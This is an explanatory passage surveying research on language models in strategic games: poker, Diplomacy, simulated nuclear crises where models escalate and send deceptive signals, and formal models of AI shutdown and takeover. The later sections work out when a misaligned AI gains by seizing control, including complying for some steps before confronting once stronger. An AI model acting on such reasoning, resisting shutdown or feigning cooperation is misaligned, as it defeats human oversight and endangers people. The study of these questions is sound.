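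Some of GPT-5.3's losses came from misreading its own cards, whose suits it got wrong about 2 percent of the time. It was also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so the opponent could infer from a second raise that it held one of those hands.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't exploit such patterns. In the small poker game, an Ann who never bluffs still earns her full third of a chip if Bob keeps calling two-thirds of the time, but she earns nothing once he notices and always folds. Provost and colleagues therefore think the models are probably highly exploitable, and an opponent who learned their habits could win more than the table shows.

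Two other 2026 papers suggest that the models can play better with help than they do unaided. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that imitation and reinforcement learning improved the style of a model's reasoning but not enough for accurate play. Their system ToolPoker, which lets a model use external tools, reached state-of-the-art play. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by language models without training or solvers.

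*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It evaluated 16 models, and selected ones played France in 20 games each against the same set of opponents. Even models with 24 billion parameters could finish and win a game, at about $1 per game. These games were between models, so they don't show whether the models could form alliances with people, as Cicero did.

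*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the no-press game. The model averaged 23 percent against a pool of programs that included Cicero, where an equal share would be 14.3 percent. All the programs in that comparison played without the equilibrium search that Cicero normally uses to choose its moves.

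## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. As in Diplomacy, a player could promise one move and order another. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so unlike a guessing game, which tests a single move, they give some evidence of how models predict and plan over a long interaction.

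### How a turn worked

The two states are fictional but resemble the superpowers around 1960. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has a far larger army and a leader with a reputation for unpredictability. Each turn, the model first assesses the situation, including how much it trusts the opponent and how good its own judgement is. It then predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal.

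Payne arranges the 30 options on a ladder, with scores from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A score of 0 means returning to the starting positions. Conventional options go up to 100, nuclear signalling starts at 125, a tactical nuclear strike scores 450, and a threat to destroy cities scores 850. The models receive descriptions of the options but not the scores.

Both sides move at the same time. Territory then shifts towards the side that escalated more, roughly in proportion to the gap in escalation. A side wins outright once its lead reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time runs out wins.

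Under the paper's detailed rules, neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted, so a false signal can mislead the opponent only about later turns. Each model gets a record of the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns. If an opponent took a nuclear action that went far beyond its signal, this betrayal stays in the record longer. It loses about 15 percent of its weight each turn, so about half remains after four turns.

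### How often the models used nuclear weapons

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side chose an option at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that all of the models used these weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. The 95 percent in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear signalling, which is milder than nuclear use. The paper reports that both sides engaged in signalling in 95 percent of games and that at least one side did in every game.

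Even the 95 percent figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because it includes threats that score above 450. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened a strategic strike when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. A game with such a threat but no nuclear strike would still count as tactical use.

The percentage is also a share of games, not of decisions. Outside final turns, the paper lists only 28 choices at 450 or above, out of roughly 600. Models also rarely choose nuclear use when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, five options in each of 76 escalation scenarios. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 percent of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

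A low rate of nuclear strikes per decision can still add up over a long game. The two players in one of Payne's games together make about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 percent of games would include one.

### Backing down and accidents

No model ever chose any of the eight options below 0, all of which concede something. When Payne reports that an opponent de-escalated, the opponent had reduced its level of force but conceded nothing. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere signalling. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 percent and an appendix gives 14 percent (4 of 28). *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers, gives 25 percent for tactical nuclear use, but that figure is for all nuclear-level actions.

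Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. The low percentages fit this conclusion, but they would be stronger evidence if the paper also reported how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves.

Journalists made their worst errors about accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent). The simulation was designed to cause them. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes* quotes a New Scientist article that lists the accidents among the models' mistakes. TechSpot reported that the AIs had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning called appropriate, but the program had substituted those actions for the lower ones the models chose.

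The program told the affected model when its move was an accident, and the model could have announced this publicly. No model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

Accidents also weaken one of Payne's main examples of deception. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) twice, both times because an accident raised its choice, once from 950 and once from 725. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. In the second GPT-5.2 case, on turn 19, the model signalled 725 and chose 725, so its signal was honest. Payne compares the signal with the recorded action of 1,000 and presents the case as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint.

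The evidence on Claude is better but still mixed. When Claude's actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time. When they scored between 200 and 500, they exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Sorting turns by action exaggerates such a pattern, because actions that exceed their signals tend to fall in the higher groups. But in one game Claude wrote that a sudden escalation would exploit the opponent's expectation of restraint, so at least some of the deception seems to have been deliberate.

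### How well they predicted each other

Payne compared each forecast with the opponent's actual move, measuring the error in points on the ladder:

| Model | Average error | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

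These figures are hard to interpret because the steps on the ladder are uneven. A model that expected border incursions (50) and faced all-out conventional war (100) was still within 50 points, while near the top a forecast that is wrong by a single step can miss by more than 100. GPT-5.2's record also benefits from its game against itself, where neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts. Always predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move might have worked about as well as the models' forecasts, but Payne doesn't report that comparison.

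Some of the worst forecasting errors came when the game was about to end. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a show of force, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 then struck.

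### Whether a known last turn changed play

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. The other nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The wins in this table exclude games against a copy:

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
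| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models did when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and all of its deadline games. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over minerals, it wrote that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover, so it used a nuclear weapon and won.

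This is the first step of backward induction. The next is to prepare for the opponent doing the same, which Claude failed to do on turn 11. In the 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 did look one turn further, writing on turn 19 that it had to set up turn 20. This doesn't show that it had planned the attack from the start, because a player who holds back for 18 turns to lull the opponent acts the same as one who notices the deadline only when it is close. Payne asked the models to forecast only the next action, so the study doesn't measure how far ahead they plan.

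Even in the open-ended games, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns at most. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the side that was slowly losing territory made no final attempt to recover before the game ended. Claude, by contrast, signalled 175 on turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2 and then chose 850. GPT-5.2 seems to have responded to a deadline only when the scenario stressed it, whereas a player who reasoned back from the end would have treated turn 40 like any other deadline.

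GPT-5.2 may also have responded to parts of the scenario text other than the deadline. The deadline scenarios were more alarming than the rest. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. The sample is also small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 percent of the time.

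Affonso's ten-round games are a cleaner test because their payoffs are the same in every round. Gemini 3 Flash, like Gemini 3 Pro, defected in the last round, but in Payne's crises its average action hardly changed when there was a deadline. A model's behavior in the last round of one game is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a deadline in another.

Teo suggests that last-round defection may indicate that models larger than those in Teo's experiments can use backward induction. But a model needs to consider only the last round to defect in it.

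### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's rules reward escalation by giving territory to the side that escalates further, and nuclear combat destroys forces but doesn't directly reduce a side's territorial score. Several scenarios also include warnings that backing down will lead allies to defect or rivals to attack elsewhere. A model that understood these incentives would have good reason not to concede, so the unused options below 0 don't show that models would refuse to compromise in general. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the study didn't use the companies' top-tier models. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when the paper came out.

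The rules alone don't explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under them. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 125 for 40 turns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which may penalise aggressive answers, but notes that outsiders can't confirm this.

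*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the objective given to AI players can also cause escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players described their moves in their own words rather than choosing from a list. In the first version, they set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

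League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives of the game rather than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the two explanations. Both could be partly right, since Payne's models differed from each other even when they had the same objective. If a single line about Red's aim can change whether a model escalates, a forecaster needs to know what goal the AI has as well as how far ahead it can plan.

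The models might also be imitating what they have read. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments add to this imbalance by publicly exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Payne objects that models copying the Cold War would have shown restraint, as the superpowers did. This is a good argument that the models weren't imitating events, but they could still be imitating the theorists, who wrote at length about wars that never happened.

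League and Dawson found a clear case of imitation in a different set of games, about the Napoleonic Wars. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation. A model that does this may not be planning, even if it explains its decision fluently.

Other evidence suggests that the models' choices are less stable than the term "strategic personalities" implies. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the history of a crisis fixed and varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

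To separate the possible causes, League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the model receives a goal or sets its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or writes them freely. A second study would start from historical crises and change the facts step by step to find when a model stops repeating history.

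## Two models of whether an AI accepts shutdown

In the simulated nuclear crises, AIs faced other AIs. In two formal models, an AI instead faces a human who can switch it off. In the off-switch game of 2016, the AI wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is, and it accepts shutdown if it trusts the human's judgement enough. In a model from January 2026, the AI has a goal of its own that it couldn't pursue after shutdown, and it fights if it cares enough about the future.

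### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the informal argument that even an AI indifferent to its own survival has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can't achieve its goal afterwards. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In the game, a robot is considering an act that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

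- Act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Propose the act and wait. She then allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to do what is best for her. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an act worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

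Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two moves.

A rational human allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The robot therefore never loses by waiting for her decision, since waiting gives it as much as acting when U is positive and as much as switching itself off when U is negative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Suppose it sees a 90 percent chance that the act is worth +10 and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8, while waiting has an expected value of 9 because the human would stop the act if it were worth −10.

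The result requires the human's decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 4, and the robot would do better to act. The result also requires the robot to be unsure of U. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from her decision, so waiting gains it nothing, and leaves it worse off if there is any chance she will decide wrongly.

### A human who makes mistakes

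How reliable does the human have to be? Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability q, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. (This example is not in the paper.) Waiting is worth

10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e),

and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). Waiting is at least as good if e is at most 1 − q. A robot that is 60 percent sure of itself puts up with a human who is wrong up to 40 percent of the time, but one that is 99 percent sure needs a human who is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. Since 1 − q is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, it defers only to someone who it thinks makes fewer mistakes than it would.

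The robot's choice depends on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. If acts like this one are good only 70 percent of the time but the robot believes the figure is 99 percent, it will bypass a human who errs 5 percent of the time. Its average payoff is then 4, when deferring to the human would have averaged 6.5.

The robot also has more reason to wait for the human when a bad act would do more harm. If a bad act has a payoff of −500 instead of −10, a robot that is 99 percent sure its act is good still expects a payoff of 4.9 from acting. But it now prefers to wait, even for a human who is wrong a third of the time, because she might prevent a bad act.

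Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human's mistakes with the logit rule, which makes costly ones rarer. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) is how quickly her chance of allowing the act rises with its value. She makes a correction when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on the act's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is an extreme case. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so by the formula a car without an off switch for the toddler is better.

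Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more often but reduced the value of its work, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

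### Careless, costly and badly informed supervisors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat the human as a rational player with a random goal. With some probability she wants what is best for her, and otherwise she wants the opposite. This represents any pattern of mistakes, since she has only two options. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the act is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that she decides correctly in each of the two cases. (The published theorem has a slip in the value of waiting, but the last line of its proof is right.)

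Separating the supervisor's two kinds of mistake shows that a robot may accept a supervisor who misses most bad acts but bypass one who stops too many good ones, a result the paper doesn't draw out. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses from bad acts that she stops but gives up the gains from good acts that she stops. Take the robot that is 90 percent sure of +10. If a cautious supervisor stops every bad act and one good act in five, waiting avoids an average loss of 1 but gives up an average gain of 1.8, so the robot bypasses her. If a careless supervisor allows every good act and nine bad acts in ten, waiting avoids an average loss of only 0.1 but gives up nothing, so the robot waits for her.

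Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to model a human as sometimes pursuing the opposite of her own good. In their version, the human first sends the robot a record of her choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses this record to estimate how much she would like a new recipe compared with her usual one. It then makes the new recipe, does nothing or asks her.

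Two models describe the limits of a person's judgement. In the first, random noise affects her judgement, and a robot that is certain of her tastes never asks her. In the second, she can't tell apart two options that are close in value. Such a robot then does worse by asking when the options are close, but loses nothing by asking when the difference is large enough for her to notice. Giving her several competing values hardly changes the results.

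Asking may also carry a penalty. With any penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. A small penalty can also deter an unsure robot. In the ±10 example, a faultless human adds only 0.1 to the payoff of a robot that is 99 percent sure, so the robot does not ask her if the penalty is larger than that.

Benavoli and colleagues also tested robots with limited computing power in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never asked. Three others tracked their uncertainty by methods of varying accuracy and made similar decisions. In this game, a robot with limited computing power can therefore defer as long as it has a rough idea of how wrong its estimate might be. The model assumes that the robot's starting beliefs about her tastes are common knowledge, which Benavoli and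 colleagues consider unlikely in practice. A follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds explicit shutdown instructions to her message.

In all these versions, the human knows at least as much as the robot about the act. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that the original theorem can fail if she doesn't, even when she is perfectly rational. In their example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

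| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing the code. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. She then refuses modern code on version 1.0, so modern code averages 2.5. Legacy code averages 1, which makes the overall average 1.75. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2.

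Full communication therefore restores deference, but Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can reduce it. In some games, the AI defers less when the human has more information, when the AI has less, or when the two can exchange a limited message. They assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, so these results don't depend on either player misunderstanding the game.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot. Each robot can take one of two actions or ask the human, who decides correctly with some probability. If each robot's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, a more reliable human makes both more willing to ask. If the robots think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's, in some cases they ask less as the human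 becomes more reliable.

They also study a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human always gives the best advice, the robot asks her whenever it has any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If she answers at random, the robot never strictly prefers to ask.

The original game ends after a single act, so the robot's planning horizon has no effect. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks a human, and it learns from its rewards when to ask.

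### An AI with a goal of its own

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) drops the assumption that the AI shares the human's goals. The misaligned AI's only reward is r for each step it keeps running. While humans control it, they permanently shut it down with probability p at each step. The AI can end this risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty of C.

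The AI weights future rewards by a discount factor δ. If it complies, the chance that it is still running after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so compliance is worth

r + δ(1 − p)r + δ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

If it confronts the humans immediately, it gets no reward in that step and the full reward in every later one, which is worth

−C + δr + δ²r + … = −C + δr / (1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step and r = 1, compliance is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the penalty for confrontation. The AI therefore confronts the humans if C is below 48.75, or about 49 steps of reward.

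At zero cost, confrontation pays if

δ / (1 − δ) > 1 / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives (1 − δ)² < pδ². Taking square roots gives 1 − δ < δ√p, or

δ > 1 / (1 + √p).

Saklakov writes the threshold as (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is the same number. For a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. By the rule of thumb that a horizon is 1/(1 − δ) steps, an AI at that threshold looks only 11 steps ahead. It confronts the humans even though shutdown would come after about 100 steps on average.

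Even with no added penalty for seizing control, the AI loses one step's reward. If it could seize control without losing that reward, it would do so whenever it gave the future any weight. The threshold therefore measures how long a future is needed to make up for that loss.

Saklakov also uses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues to claim that almost every misaligned AI gains by confrontation. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, the theorem shows that most goals favour keeping options open over shutdown, since shutdown leaves an agent only one state to be in. But the theorem covers only which option is best for most goals, not how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. In Saklakov's own examples, some misaligned AIs do better by complying, such as one with a discount factor of 0.9, a shutdown risk of 10 percent and a conflict cost of 5.

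An aligned AI never confronts the humans in this model, but only because Saklakov defines an aligned AI as one whose cost of confrontation is prohibitively high.

### Takeovers that can fail

The assumption that takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that failure means immediate shutdown. At zero cost, confrontation is then worth sδ/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent, that is 99s, against 50.25 for compliance, so s must be above about 51 percent. This threshold and the figures in the table are this reference's own calculations from Saklakov's formulas. The table keeps the shutdown risk at 1 percent and varies how much the AI cares about the future:

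| Discount factor | Rough horizon in steps | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth risking at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | None | None |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 908 | 9% |

Compliance is worth at most 1/p, or 100 steps of reward, because shutdown eventually comes. The value of permanent safety from shutdown grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. A patient enough AI will therefore give up any fixed amount of reward for permanent safety, or try for it with any chance of success, however small. This conclusion assumes that the AI keeps the same goal over its whole horizon and that more time always brings more reward under that goal.

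Lowering the shutdown risk raises the chance of success an AI needs before it will attempt a takeover, from 51 to 92 percent if the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent at a discount factor of 0.99. The AI acts on its own estimates of the shutdown risk and its chance of success. If it overrates its chances, it will attempt takeovers that fail, and if it underrates them, it will comply when it could have won.

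Saklakov considers only two plans, to confront immediately or never. This is reasonable as long as the risk, the cost and the chance of success stay fixed, but an AI might expect to become stronger. Suppose, again at a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 1 percent, that the AI's chance of success is 60 percent now and will be 90 percent in ten steps. Confronting now is worth 59, complying forever is worth 50, and complying for ten steps before confronting is worth 82. An AI that follows the third plan behaves during those ten steps exactly like one that will never confront.

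### Patience and the shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) also links patience to shutdown resistance, but without Saklakov's specific payoffs. It considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop humans from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The agent needn't maximise an average payoff, but it must meet several conditions, including choosing by backward induction. Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers the button pressed or unpressed, it will act to bring that about, and that more patient agents will give up more now to influence the button later. Since useful agents also need some patience, he sees a worrying trade-off between usefulness and accepting shutdown.

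*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, models an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. The agent can either shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. If there are n such states and the discount factor is high enough, the agent avoids shutdown under n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training, or 90 percent of them when there are nine states.

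In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that treating this share as a probability assumes the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be evenly split on whether to steal an albino snake. Modern AI systems generalise from their training in a similar way, so an agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests would probably respect them in new situations too.

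Thorstad's objection to Thornley's argument is that it leaves out what a shutdown request tells the agent. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its plan is a disaster worth −500, and otherwise expects +10. It also knows that the human would ask it to stop in 90 percent of disasters and 5 percent of other cases. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 15 percent, and the value of going ahead falls from 4.9 to about −68, so the AI stops. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

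This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it works only if the AI cares about what the human is trying to prevent. Saklakov's AI would treat the same request as a sign that p had gone up, and so would have more reason to fight. Thorstad argues that those who expect catastrophe have to defend the assumption that AIs will care so little about human preferences, because this assumption is much stronger than the claim that AIs won't always do what we want.

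Another approach is to keep patience from giving an agent a reason to seek survival. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. In one small grid game, the agent has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more by pressing a button. The trained agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but it is equally likely to choose the short game and the long one. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer life. Thorstad points out that it will also turn down extra time in half of cases, however much good it could do with that time.

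### Why the model predicts conflict

So far, Saklakov's humans have shut the AI down at a fixed rate. He then lets them choose between trusting the AI and striking first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The human's payoff comes first:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts | High, high | Very low, value of confrontation |
| Human strikes first | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

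The theorem assumes that both sides are rational and that their incentives are common knowledge. If the AI would lose nothing by confrontation, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium, and the two sides end up in conflict. If it would lose something, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

The argument for conflict has three steps. First, the AI would rather fight a human who trusts it than cooperate with her. Second, the human knows this, so she strikes first. Third, the AI knows that she will, so it fights as well. If the AI strictly gains by fighting, the first step is enough to show that trust and cooperation are not a Nash equilibrium, and it requires no knowledge of the other side's reasoning. The second and third steps predict what happens instead, and they rely on common knowledge, though only its first few layers. If the human wrongly thought the AI was harmless, she would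 trust it, and the argument would not get past the first step.

If the AI neither gains nor loses by fighting, even the first step fails, and peace is still a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov rules out this equilibrium by assuming that an indifferent AI might attack.

The third step also depends on the AI's payoff from resisting a prepared human, which Saklakov gives only as "low". An AI that submits when the human strikes gets 0. If resisting gives it less than 0, the AI should submit when it expects an attack. But the human should trust an AI that will submit, and the AI should fight a human who trusts it. The best replies then form a cycle, as in matching pennies, and in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random, so conflict is possible but not certain.

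Common knowledge matters more for the half of the theorem that offers hope. Suppose the human's payoff is 10 if she trusts a cooperative AI, 0 if she strikes first, and -1,000 if she trusts an AI that fights. She should trust the AI only if she thinks the chance it will fight is below about 1 percent, so she may not trust even a harmless AI.

Her doubt can then make a peaceful AI dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a conflict cost of 60, the AI prefers to comply if it expects a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, but to fight if it expects 2 percent. As in the electronic mail game, two sides that would both prefer to cooperate can fail to do so because neither is sure enough of the other. Saklakov accepts that alignment must be evident as well as real, and separately argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives may be computationally intractable. If so, the common knowledge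 that the theorem assumes would rarely exist.

Treating the shutdown risk as fixed while the human decides whether to trust raises a further problem. If trust meant that she would never shut the AI down, p would be 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, compliance would then be worth 100 and confrontation at most 99, so the AI would cooperate whatever its goal. The theorem therefore applies only to a human who trusts the AI but still might shut it down. She could remove the motive for conflict by giving up the ability to shut the AI down, but she would then have no protection if it were dangerous for some other reason.

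Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies that an AI has a third option besides complying and confronting. It could cooperate while building its own industry in space, for example on Mars, gradually reducing the risk of shutdown until humans could no longer shut it down. Compared with Saklakov's model, an early conflict would harm the AI more, because it would cut the AI off from factories it still needed, and cooperation would benefit it more, as it would if the two sides could trade.

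Potapov gives no numbers, but we can calculate an example with Saklakov's formulas. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step for 50 steps, then none. Compliance is worth 68, compared with 50 if the risk stayed at 1 percent, and the AI fights only if the cost of fighting is below about 31, compared with 49. A falling shutdown risk therefore makes peace more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The rest of Potapov's case depends on how much an early conflict would cost an AI that still relied on human industry, and on whether humans would keep cooperating with an AI that was working to escape their control.

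## A model in which humans and AIs trade or attack

Saklakov's AI earns the same reward per step whether or not humans are around, so its only reason to keep the peace is to avoid losses from a fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what changes if the two sides can also trade. They propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. They argue that the profits from trade would then make war a bad choice for both sides.

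### Attack or ignore

The model covers AIs that have goals at least partly in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful, meaning they might win or lose a war against humans. Salib and Goldstein define strategic reasoning as anticipating other agents' decisions and using those predictions in one's own plans, or "the ability to use game theory". They divide it into planning, understanding what others believe and want, situational awareness, and deception. They argue that AI systems already have much of this ability, citing GPT-4's results on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and Cicero's broken alliances in Diplomacy. Their definition doesn't specify how far ahead an AI must look or how accurate its predictions must be.

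Under current law an AI is its developer's property. A company would rather run a system that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the second one, and courts and police would back its decision. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as one player each. Either side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The AI's payoff comes first:

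| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000. Once the payoffs are given, strategic reasoning hardly matters, because the AI would attack even if it had no idea what humans would do.

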